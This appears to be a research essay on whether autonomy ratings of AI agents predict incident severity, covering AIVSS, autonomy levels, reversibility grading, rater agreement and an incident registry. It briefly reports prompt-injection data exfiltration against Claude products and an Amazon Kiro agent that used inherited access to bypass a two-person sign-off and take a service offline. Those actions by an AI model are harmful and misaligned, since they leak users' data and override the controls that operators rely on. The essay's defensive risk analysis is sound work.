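*AIVSS*, an unfinished draft from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, assesses a flaw by whether attackers are exploiting it, how autonomous and powerful the agent is, and how critical the affected systems are. Each of these questions has three possible answers, which makes 27 combinations. The following outcomes apply when there is no known exploitation and no public method of attack.

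| Agent | Contained impact | Significant impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot: constrained, under human oversight | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Specialist: autonomous within one domain | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Prime mover: broad autonomy | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |

"Out-of-cycle" means acting before the next regular maintenance. An assistant like Copilot would get that priority if a leak threatened the whole organisation, and "scheduled" if it affected only a major business function. The decision about EchoLeak would therefore depend on the leak's impact, not on the assistant's low autonomy. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends assessing the agent's level periodically for the whole system rather than separately for each flaw. That would give researchers something close to the advance rating they need to test prediction.

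The draft tree is closer to adding scores than it looks. If each answer scores 0, 1 or 2 and the three are summed, simple cut-offs reproduce 23 of the 27 outcomes: defer at 0, scheduled at 1 or 2, out-of-cycle at 3 and immediate from 4 upwards. Two of the four exceptions come from gates, because critical impact or active exploitation alone guarantees at least an out-of-cycle response. The draft also does not use the AIVSS score or its severity band, although OWASP describes the tree as a way of translating them, and it is still unclear how the tree and the score will fit together.

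### Objections and replies

A gate protects only against the conditions that its designers thought of, and only where they judge those conditions correctly. Posts under Willison's *lethal-trifecta* tag include several outgoing routes that developers believed they had closed. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could make Anthropic's Claude Cowork upload a user's files to the attacker's account. Cowork could contact only approved addresses by default, but Anthropic's own file service was one of them. In July, a researcher got personal details out of the Claude chat assistant through a gap in its rules about which web pages it could open. An agent may also find another route on its own when someone blocks a tool. Defenders of gates can reply that an additive score would have missed these gaps too, and that engineers using a gate at least know what to look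 for. Anthropic closed the July gap by removing the assistant's ability to follow further links from pages it had fetched, a specific repair that anyone can test.

Gates are also coarse. Many useful agents have all three of Meta's properties, and the rule doesn't distinguish the agents that would cause the worst incidents from the rest. This is a serious weakness for forecasting severity, because a yes-or-no rating produces even more ties than a three-level one. It matters less if the gate is used to trigger a control. An organisation can use the gate to decide whether an agent needs supervision and a separate estimate of impact to decide how much, as CERT/CC's draft partly does.

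The objection that Meta's rule omits accidents is harder to answer. The research agent with forty read-only tools lacks only sensitive access, and the database agent lacks only untrusted input. Both therefore pass the rule, although the database agent could erase the company's customer data by mistake. Meta lists agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the problems that its rule does not solve. A second gate could address accidents by requiring approval for any irreversible change to a live system, whether or not an attacker could be involved. But that gate would also apply to one of Meta's own examples of a compliant design, an internal coding agent that changes production systems with as little human involvement as possible.

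One objection is that gates forbid the agents people most want. An email assistant is useful because it reads strangers' messages, has access to the user's private information and sends replies. Meta concedes that some valuable uses will be hard to fit within the rule, such as background processes where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective. Even when restricting one of these capabilities is possible, it makes an agent less useful. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode that limits outgoing requests, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that the mode involves trade-offs in usefulness and is "not meant for everyone".

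Meta proposes human approval as the gate, but evidence that Anthropic published in August 2026 casts doubt on how well that works. During coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, which checks commands automatically, would have blocked 89% of these commands. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. This result is compatible with a true success rate on similar attacks of up to 0.4% if the attempts were independent, or up to about 4% if attempts within each of the 72 scenarios tended to succeed or fail together. Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant approval requests, but he wanted more independent confirmation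 and doubted that it could stop an agent from running a malicious software package that looked like a normal part of the job.

If automatic checks hold up against attackers who adapt to them, the argument for forbidding Meta's combination weakens, because Meta intended the rule to last only until models could reliably resist prompt injection. The argument for limiting irreversible actions would remain, since it does not depend on there being an attacker.

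## The case against reading ratings as severity forecasts

Sceptics about autonomy ratings argue that a rating mainly describes how someone set the agent up and who can step in. Severity depends on what the agent touches and whether anyone can undo what it did, so two agents with the same rating can cause very different losses. For example, when an agent can delete a company's customer records, an approval step gives someone a chance to stop a bad deletion, but the backup determines how much the company loses if nobody stops it.

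### Five roles for the user

The argument is clearest for a scale that measures only supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and it names each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
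| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs credentials or reaches a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

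Feng and colleagues describe the same agent at all five levels of autonomy. Each time, it has the same model, tools and computer and is asked for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. Only the user's role changes. They conclude that autonomy is a design choice, separate from the agent's capability and environment, so developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a simple one use a calculator unsupervised. A sceptic would add that the computer holds the same files at level 1 as at level 5, so the worst deletion the agent could carry out is also the same.

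*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adopts the five roles and adds a separate scale for agency, meaning what a system can perceive and affect. The scale runs from reasoning about supplied text, through read-only access to outside sources, to final actions such as payments and official filings. The paper treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. Two of its examples differ in much the same way as the research agent and the database agent. One scans new legislation and posts briefings without approval, while the other updates official records, but only when a person triggers each step.

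Safin and Balta disagree with Feng and colleagues about whether designers can set autonomy and agency independently, but the two groups give similar practical advice. Safin and Balta want highly autonomous agents to have less power, because people catch fewer mistakes when they supervise less. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes work and level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions. If developers followed this advice, agents with higher autonomy ratings would tend to have milder incidents.

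Some evidence from actual use shows that more autonomous actions can have less potential for harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's Claude model to score 998,481 tool calls for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences and 10 that it could cause substantial harm, so "risk" here is close to severity. Calls that moved containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while routine checks on whether systems were running averaged 1.1 and 8.0.

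In Anthropic's data, tool calls that planted hidden code to steal access keys scored high on both risk and autonomy, at 6.0 and 8.0. Anthropic chose its examples from the extremes, so they don't show the overall correlation. The risk scores are also estimates of possible harm, and Anthropic believes many of the riskiest calls came from security tests.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose using their levels in autonomy certificates, which would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company. It would also submit an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The outside body would run private tests before issuing the certificate, and the developer would have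 to renew it after changes such as adding a tool that can alter a database.

A level 3 certificate could support an argument that an agent is safe for high-stakes work because it will consult its user first, but the certificate would not limit the loss if the user gave bad advice. Feng and colleagues also warn that a level 4 agent carries risks similar to a level 5 agent's if it needs only a simple approval to take the same actions.

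One proposed test for assigning autonomy levels measures how much user involvement an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate. The evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds involvement in stages. This method is a problem for forecasting severity because an unreliable agent could get a low autonomy level even if its owner plans to leave it unsupervised.

### Where automation enters expected loss

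Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, express the difference between supervision and severity as a formula for the expected loss from one decision:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and automation) × expected severity given harm

The derivation starts from the assumption that a decision costs nothing unless it causes harm. Expected loss is then the probability of harm multiplied by the average severity of harm when it occurs:

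expected loss = P(harm) × expected severity given harm

Srivastava and Sah also assume that harm can only follow from a failure, and that automation does not change how often failures happen. This gives:

P(harm) = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and automation)

In the full formula, automation appears only in the middle term, the probability that a failure causes harm. More automation raises that probability because people have fewer chances to stop a bad output before it takes effect.

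In one numerical example, a lender uses AI to process 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and harmful failures cost an average of $50,000 each.

| | High automation | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per month | 30 | 30 |
| Share of failures that cause harm | 85% | 15% |
| Harmful incidents per month | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Average severity | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss per month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

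In this model, high automation makes the expected loss almost six times as large, but the average loss per incident is the same. An automation rating could therefore predict total losses very well without predicting at all how severe the next incident will be.

The worst incident of the month would still tend to be larger with high automation, because there are more incidents. Suppose one in 100 harmful incidents costs over $1 million. The highly automated lender then has about a 23% chance of at least one such incident in a month, compared with about 4% for the lender with human review. Someone who judged severity from newspaper reports of the largest losses might wrongly conclude that automation makes each failure worse.

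### Does severity stay the same?

Srivastava and Sah's formula can't settle whether automation affects severity, because they assume that it doesn't. The formula's last term should be the expected severity when harm occurs at the system's level of automation. They leave the level out of this term and don't list this among the theorem's assumptions. Later, they concede that an agent's failures may compound over several actions before anyone detects them, which would increase severity. They also list the relationship between severity and automation as an open question.

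Feng and colleagues raise the same concern that simple errors by level 5 agents can compound over many steps. The longest uninterrupted runs have been getting longer in at least one product. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted working time for its coding agent, Claude Code, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Whether extra time adds damage depends on the task. An agent that pays one false invoice a minute will have paid 45 if someone checks after 45 minutes, compared with five if someone checks after five minutes. But an agent that misreads a public web page for 45 minutes may have done no damage.

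Srivastava and Sah's main illustration also suggests that severity can depend on supervision. After a faulty software deployment in August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2013). The firm eventually lost more than $460 million. Knight was using conventional trading software, not an AI agent, but an agent that acts quickly could run up losses in the same way.

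Srivastava and Sah imagine that Knight had a switch to halt trading after five minutes and required human approval for abnormal orders. They represent these safeguards by lowering the probability of harm from 0.9 to 0.15. But a switch that halts trading after five minutes mostly reduces the loss rather than preventing it. If Knight had lost money at a steady rate, five minutes would have cost about $51 million. At least part of the benefit therefore belongs in the severity term.

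They also calculate a probability from this single loss. They treat their figure of $440 million as the expected loss and divide it by 0.9, their estimate of the automation level, times $500 million, their estimate of the most Knight could have lost. They interpret the result, 0.98, as the probability that the deployment would fail. But one realised loss is not enough to determine that probability. Under the same formula, a deployment with a 1% chance of failure would have an expected loss of only $4.5 million, and it could still lose $440 million if it failed. With the SEC's figure of $460 million, the calculation gives an impossible probability of 1.02.

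Human approval can also affect average severity by stopping some failures and not others. In the lending example, people review only approvals above $10,000. Suppose 15 of the 30 monthly failures involve these large loans and would cost $90,000 each, while the other 15 involve smaller loans and would cost $10,000 each. Without review, the average harmful incident costs $50,000. If reviewers catch 85% of the large-loan failures, about 17 harmful incidents remain, with an average cost of about $20,400. Removing the review would then make incidents more common and more severe on average. The same could happen when a developer moves an agent from level 4 to level 5, because the approvals at level 4 cover consequential actions.

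Some evidence from incidents also counts against the strict sceptical view. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred at both low and high autonomy. However, some high-autonomy incidents harmed people who had never used the agent, and some involved actions nobody could undo. For example, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. By contrast, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeatedly declared its love for a journalist in 2023, the journalist could end the conversation by closing the window.

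The comparison doesn't isolate autonomy, because Kiro, unlike the chatbot, could also change a live service. These cases better fit a weaker version of the sceptical view, that autonomy can make an incident more severe, but how much more depends on what the agent can damage.

### Rating actions instead of agents

If severity depends mostly on what an agent does, an organisation could grade actions instead of agents. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the results of test attacks on a seven-level scale, based mostly on whether someone can reverse the action, whether it affects anyone besides the user, and whether it gives anyone new access or powers. Under this approach, saving an attacker's note in a private file is minor, while sharing a confidential document with an outsider is serious, whatever the agent's autonomy rating. *AgentTrust* (2026) has a similar rubric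 based on reversibility, scope and the use of passwords or keys.

A grade can also guide a decision before the action happens. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies each proposed tool call by what recovery would take.

| Class | Recovery | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | None needed, because nothing changes | Act freely |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
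| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse or compensate for the consequence | Never act autonomously |

The same action can belong to different classes in different deployments. An edit to a private file can be class R1 if the system saves a full copy beforehand, the agent has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the edit became class R4 when the system could not save a copy.

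Grading actions could also avoid many unnecessary approval requests. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it studied were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An organisation could restrict those calls and let the same agent do the rest of its work freely.

Reversibility is only one part of severity, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. A $5 payment and a $5 million payment may be equally irreversible. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents' awareness of risk, therefore has separate dimensions for an action's direct harm, its scale, how much other systems depend on what it changes, and its reversibility. Undoing an action can also cause harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved file after simulating a later edit, they erased that edit in all eight cases.

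Graders also have to make assumptions about who might see a change and who can repair it. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a register of tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of the ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat this comparison as a measure of accuracy or independent agreement, because Sufi approved most of the ratings in batches after seeing the AI's suggestions.

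Judging actions one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations, such as reading a customer's file and then sending a message. Waghmare and Sufi's system therefore treats any call that could send data out as R4 once the agent has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list.

In 2,158 recorded test runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where that action could be identified. A rule that asks before every change would have paused it in 18. All 11 extra catches depended on treating web visits as a possible way to leak data. The rule would have added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The improvement came from adding information about the agent's exposure, which the lethal trifecta also uses.

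### The reply from those who rate whole agents

An organisation has to decide whether to deploy an agent before the agent has taken any actions. A bank considering a payments agent must set the agent's permissions and spending limit, and choose its supervisors, without knowing which payments the agent will get wrong. Action grades can help once the agent proposes a payment, but the bank needs some assessment of the whole agent first.

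*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assessment that includes the actions an agent could take. It profiles a particular deployment, because the same product poses a different risk with read-only access to test data than with credentials for live systems. Each profile covers the agent's autonomy, its field of work, the classes of action it may and may not take, and the controls around it. An institution can compile a basic profile from its own documents and settings before it runs the agent.

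Hsu and colleagues keep these parts separate instead of combining them into one score. Their twelve classes of action range from reading data to moving funds, changing access rights and creating other agents. Judging by actions alone, they consider a fully autonomous read-only agent less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They add that access to sensitive data can make the read-only agent much riskier.

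This answers much of the sceptics' objection, because an organisation can rate an agent in advance by the most damaging actions it can take. But the list of actions has to match the agent's real powers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces the reach of a mistake to the agent's credentials, permissions and network routes, which a warning in the prompt does not remove. For the database agent with administrator's rights, the list would include almost anything someone can do to the company's records. Agents working together may also have powers that none has alone. One might retrieve account details while another prepares a payment and a third submits it.

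Autonomy is harder to establish before deployment than permissions are. Hsu and colleagues would move an agent to a higher autonomy tier if its supervisors approved everything by reflex, but the evidence of reflexive approval comes from approval logs. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. An agent's autonomy can therefore rise after it is rated, even if its permissions stay the same. A severity estimate made before deployment should start with the permissions, then allow for the extra damage the agent could do if its supervisors stopped checking.

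## Whether raters agree on an agent's score

Suppose two assessors read the same documents about a payments agent, and one rates its autonomy 4 out of 10 while the other rates it 7. A study comparing such ratings with later losses would partly measure who did the rating. It therefore helps to check whether different people would give the same rating before asking whether ratings predict severity.

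### How disagreement limits prediction

Measurement theory treats a score as a true value plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between agents, so it runs from 0 (all error) to 1 (no error). If errors in the rating are unrelated to errors in measuring the outcome, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of rating × reliability of outcome)

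On average, a study will find a correlation equal to the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The true correlation can't exceed 1, so that square root is the highest correlation a study can find on average. If an autonomy rating has a reliability of 0.6 and a severity measure has a reliability of 0.8, the maximum is √0.48, or about 0.69. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study would find about 0.35 on average.

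Averaging several raters' scores raises the ceiling because their random errors partly cancel out. If each of three raters has a reliability of 0.6, their average has a reliability of about 0.82, and the ceiling rises to 0.81. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all three raters share because they relied on the same misleading document. Agreement also doesn't show that a rating is useful, since raters could agree perfectly on how many tools an agent has even if that number is unrelated to severity.

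Judgements of severity can be unreliable too. In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged 895 possible harms from AI applications, with three raters for each harm. Their average Cohen's kappa for severity was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If one person's severity judgements had a reliability of 0.09, even a perfect autonomy rating could not correlate with them above 0.30. These harms were imagined, and raters should find it easier to agree on recorded financial losses. Coders can also agree much more when they have accounts of past events. Wang and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.95 when they sorted incidents into low and high autonomy, but someone rating an agent before deployment has no such account.

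### Rating autonomy from code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried rating agents without running them, by reading the orchestration code that passes information between the language model, its tools and the user. Their scheme has two attributes of the agent's impact and three of oversight, each with three levels.

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Kappa |
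|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Impact: environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Full access to the internet and local machine | 0.60 |
| Oversight: orchestration | Predetermined interactions | Interactions without a set end | 0.67 |
| Oversight: human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
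| Oversight: observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

In an early pilot, three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Some levels correspond to a single setting in the code, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". The overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues consider substantial agreement.

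The low agreement on actions is a concern because an agent's possible actions are probably among the best guides to severity. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or other frameworks, which makes the code harder to review. The sample's small size also matters. Eight of the ten applications had the highest final rating for actions, so raters would often have agreed by chance, which greatly lowers kappa. If the individual ratings had the same distribution as the final ones, pairs of raters agreed about 78% of the time on actions and 80% on orchestration, even though the kappas were very different.

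Percent agreement is more useful for choosing controls for one agent, but kappa is more informative for prediction, because a rating that puts nearly every agent at the same level can't show which will cause the worst incident.

Code also leaves out much of what matters in deployment. It doesn't show how users will respond to requests for approval, or whether they understand what they are approving. An agent in a sandbox may still reach other systems through APIs. A main agent may consult the user regularly while its subagents work unsupervised.

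A later scheme, *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), also works from code and documentation, but it rates how well an agent is engineered rather than how autonomous it is. Language models assess 40 capabilities, such as whether an agent's runs have a limit, and fixed rules turn the assessments into a level from 0 to 7. Of 30 public code repositories, 12 received no definite level because the models had not seen the necessary files. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence was changed. The choice of files to examine can therefore matter more than the scoring method.

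### Agreement on AIVSS scores

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) report what appears to be the only rater study of AIVSS. They used AIVSS to assess threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. After two practice examples, eight raters from universities and industry assessed 25 threats between them. The raters filled in the CVSS metrics and the ten agent factors, and the researchers calculated the scores and severity bands.

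Pairs of raters assigned the same band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends a minimum alpha of 0.67, 0.70 or 0.80, depending on the consequences of an error. The estimate meets the strictest minimum, but the interval extends well below the most lenient one.

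These results are encouraging, but they cover only agreement on the rating bands. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5 of AIVSS, which averages the base score and the factor sum. For a flaw with a base score of 6.0, every factor sum from 2.5 to 8 gives a Medium rating. So two raters could disagree about most of the agent's properties and still count as agreeing completely.

The result may not carry over to version 0.8 either. In version 0.5, a half-point disagreement on one factor changes any score by about 0.24 points. In version 0.8, the same disagreement changes the score less for flaws with base scores above 5 and more for those below, so raters' scores could be closer together on severe flaws and further apart on mild ones.

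There seem to be no similar studies of the other agent ratings discussed here, such as MI9's index and ARC. This gap is common in research on agents. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), panels scored platforms from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. The researchers added up the results but didn't keep the individual raters' scores, so they couldn't calculate agreement.

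### How consistently professionals use CVSS

The evidence on CVSS is more extensive, and it applies directly to AIVSS, which starts from the CVSS base score. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, recruited 196 people who used CVSS in their work. Each scored four of eight flaws and weaknesses with version 3.1. The researchers focused on metrics that experienced users had described as problematic, so the study shows where scoring is inconsistent but not how much raters usually disagree.

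For a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, about 70% of participants said the attack came over a network and 30% said it was local. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on the Scope metric, which records whether a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component, for all five flaws examined, and agreement was close to zero. Version 4.0 of CVSS replaced Scope with separate impact ratings for other systems. That makes the question more explicit, but raters still have to decide which other systems a flaw can affect. Microsoft and NVD disagreed about this for EchoLeak.

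People also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. When 59 participants scored two of the same items again nine months later, 68% put at least one in a different severity band, and 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) changed band. Some of the disagreement between raters is therefore random variation in each person's judgement, which averaging could reduce. But some raters may choose inputs to get the score they want. One participant admitted arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector to force a low score.

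More experienced users were no more accurate. Those who said they consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never consulted it. Together, the personal characteristics in the analysis explained only about 12% of the differences in accuracy. Wunder and colleagues conclude that the problem lies more in the metrics and their documentation than in the users.

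Aviv and colleagues' raters may have agreed more because they had practice examples and a fixed description of each system. Version 0.5 of AIVSS also roughly halves any difference in the base score. An organisation whose staff have to work out how an agent is deployed should expect less agreement than Aviv and colleagues found.

### Unclear rules and missing information

Middle categories are a likely source of disagreement between raters. Aviv and colleagues scored a factor 0.5 if it was "partially present or deployment-dependent", which covers two different situations. An agent that needs approval only for large payments is partly autonomous wherever it runs, while an agent that one customer supervises and another leaves alone may be fully autonomous in the deployment where an incident happens. Raters may also disagree about whether an agent like the database agent, which has one very powerful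 tool, has "broad" tools.

More precise scoring rules can help raters agree. Aviv and colleagues counted non-determinism only if a decision by the language model helped the attack succeed, and self-modification only if the agent could change its own code, instructions, settings or rules while running. This prevents raters from giving points to every system that contains a language model.

Human approval is harder to define. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions require approval. People often disagree about that too. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators judged whether an agent in each of 156 scenarios should act, ask first or respond in one of two other ways. Their alpha was 0.44. *Future of Work with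 AI Agents* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.51 for AI experts' judgements of how much human involvement was feasible in various work tasks.

The word "autonomy" can mean different things. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) use it in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* to mean how well agents perform as tasks become more complex, not how little supervision they have.

Raters also need information that developers often don't publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents using public sources and correspondence with developers. It uses Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels, which are defined by the user's role, and gives many agents a range instead of a single level. Claude Code, for example, ranges from level 1 to level 4 because users can have it plan without acting or let it take many steps without approval.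 Agents built with HubSpot's Breeze platform are at levels 1 to 3 while someone designs them, but can be at level 5 once an event triggers them automatically. A single level for such a product would be a poor guide to the autonomy of any particular deployment.

The index has 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total, and 227 are empty. The proportion is much higher for safety, where 135 of 240 fields are empty. Only nine agents have documented sandboxing or similar isolation, which a rater would need to know about to judge how far a mistake could spread. Missing information is also more common for types of agent that tend to be more autonomous. Among safety fields, 44% are empty for chat agents, 60% for browser agents and 66% for enterprise agents. If raters assume the worst whenever information is missing, their scores will partly measure how much the developer publishes.

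A second annotator reviewed every entry in the index, and the team had to resolve only 37 discrepancies. But checking someone else's answer is easier than finding it from scratch, so this low number doesn't show that two people working separately would agree.

### Ratings that go out of date

A rating that everyone agreed on can also become wrong when the agent changes. The latest edition of the index describes agents as they were on 31 December 2025, and many will have changed since then. Customers may be able to change an agent themselves by adding a powerful tool, because 20 of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

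Suppose someone gives payment tools with broad authority to the online assistant in OWASP's goal-manipulation scenario. Its tools factor rises from 0 to 1 and its AIVSS score rises from 7.1 to 7.8, which is still High. More importantly, an attacker who controls the assistant could now steal money. That should raise the base score of 2.1, but it will stay too low unless someone reassesses the flaw.

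Rater studies do not detect this problem, because two raters using the same outdated list of tools can agree perfectly. If organisations add permissions more often than they remove them, old ratings will tend to be too low, especially for agents that have gained the most permissions. Raters should therefore record the agent's version and the tools and permissions they assumed, so that readers can tell when a rating no longer applies.

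### Coarse bands or fine scores

Raters usually agree more when they choose between a few broad categories. In *DelegationBench*, alpha rose from 0.44 to 0.54 when the researchers merged the four possible answers into two, acting or not acting. But broad categories give less information about which agents are likely to have the worst incidents.

Suppose agents' true scores follow a bell curve and rise steadily with severity. Dividing the agents into a high half and a low half keeps only about 80% of the correlation with severity, even if raters put every agent in the correct half. If the severity measure has a reliability of 0.8, the highest correlation a study could expect to observe is then 0.71. A fine-grained score with a reliability of just 0.6 has almost the same maximum, 0.69. Using three equal groups instead of two raises the maximum to 0.80, again if raters make no mistakes.

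Those ceilings for bands assume that raters can place agents in the right bands. AIVSS instead calculates a fine-grained score from the raters' answers and converts it to a band. The conversion can make agreement look better, but it doesn't remove errors in the answers and it discards some of the differences between agents. Organisations that want to test whether a rating predicts severity should keep the individual answers and fine-grained scores, even if they use bands to choose controls.

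A coarse question is more useful when raters can check the answer directly. One example is the yes-or-no question of whether an agent's credentials allow it to delete live data, which raters can answer by inspecting its permissions. They should rarely disagree about it, and the answer is closely related to how much damage the agent could do.

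## What incident records show

Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry does not measure how bad the harm was, so it cannot show whether autonomy ratings predict severity. In the registry, 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents involve realised harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants, but most of this difference comes from how the incidents became public.

### The Agent Incident Registry

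Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability databases, vendors' disclosures, academic papers and court records. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Their main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself. It excludes cases where a person acted on an AI system's output. Of those 336 records, 81 (24%) involved realised harm.

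The registry has four autonomy labels. An assistant acts only while responding to a user. An approval-gated system needs explicit confirmation before a consequential action. A semi-autonomous agent takes several consequential steps by itself within a task from a user. A fully autonomous agent acts without anyone's approval, like a bot that keeps choosing and publishing posts.

Each record also has a label for how the event became public. "In the wild" means someone observed a real attack or attempted attack, and "safety failure" means the system failed without an attacker. "Responsible disclosure" mostly covers flaws that people reported in released products, and "research demonstration" covers researchers' own tests. The table shows how many records in each group involved realised harm.

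| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

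Realised harm occurred in 78 of 94 records of attacks and safety failures, but in only 3 of 242 records of disclosures and demonstrations. The autonomy groups differ mainly in their mix of these two kinds of record. Attacks and safety failures make up 8% of the records about assistants, 8% of those about approval-gated systems, 31% of those about semi-autonomous agents and 56% of those about fully autonomous ones. These percentages are close to the shares with realised harm in the bottom row, so the mix of records accounts for most of the difference in harm between the groups. Among attacks and safety failures, harm occurred in 6 of 7 records about assistants, both of those about approval-gated systems, 40 of 52 about semi-autonomous agents and 30 of 33 about fully autonomous ones.

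Kumar and colleagues also used direct standardisation, which estimates what share of each group's records would be harmful if all four groups had the same mix of report types. For each group, they averaged the harmful shares across report types, weighting each type by its size in the whole catalogue. For all 487 records, the standardised shares are 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated systems, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. The same method gives about 23%, 28%, 22% and 32% for the 336 records in the table. Fully autonomous agents still have the highest share, but by a much smaller margin. The figures for approval-gated systems are especially uncertain because they depend heavily on two records.

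Adjusting for report type may hide part of a real effect. If autonomy makes harm more likely, more of the incidents involving autonomous agents will become public as attacks or safety failures, and comparing agents only within each type of report leaves out that increase. Autonomy may therefore increase harm, but the registry's rise from 8% to 54% is not a usable estimate of how much.

Even a cleaner comparison would measure whether harm occurred, not how severe it was. An event or campaign usually gets one record however many people it affected, so a leak of one customer's address would count the same as a leak of a million addresses. Kumar and colleagues planned to record financial losses, reversibility and the agent's authority, but too few sources gave this information. Tool access is unknown in all 487 records, so researchers can't use the registry to test whether tool breadth predicts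 severity or whether the fully autonomous agents also had the most powerful tools.

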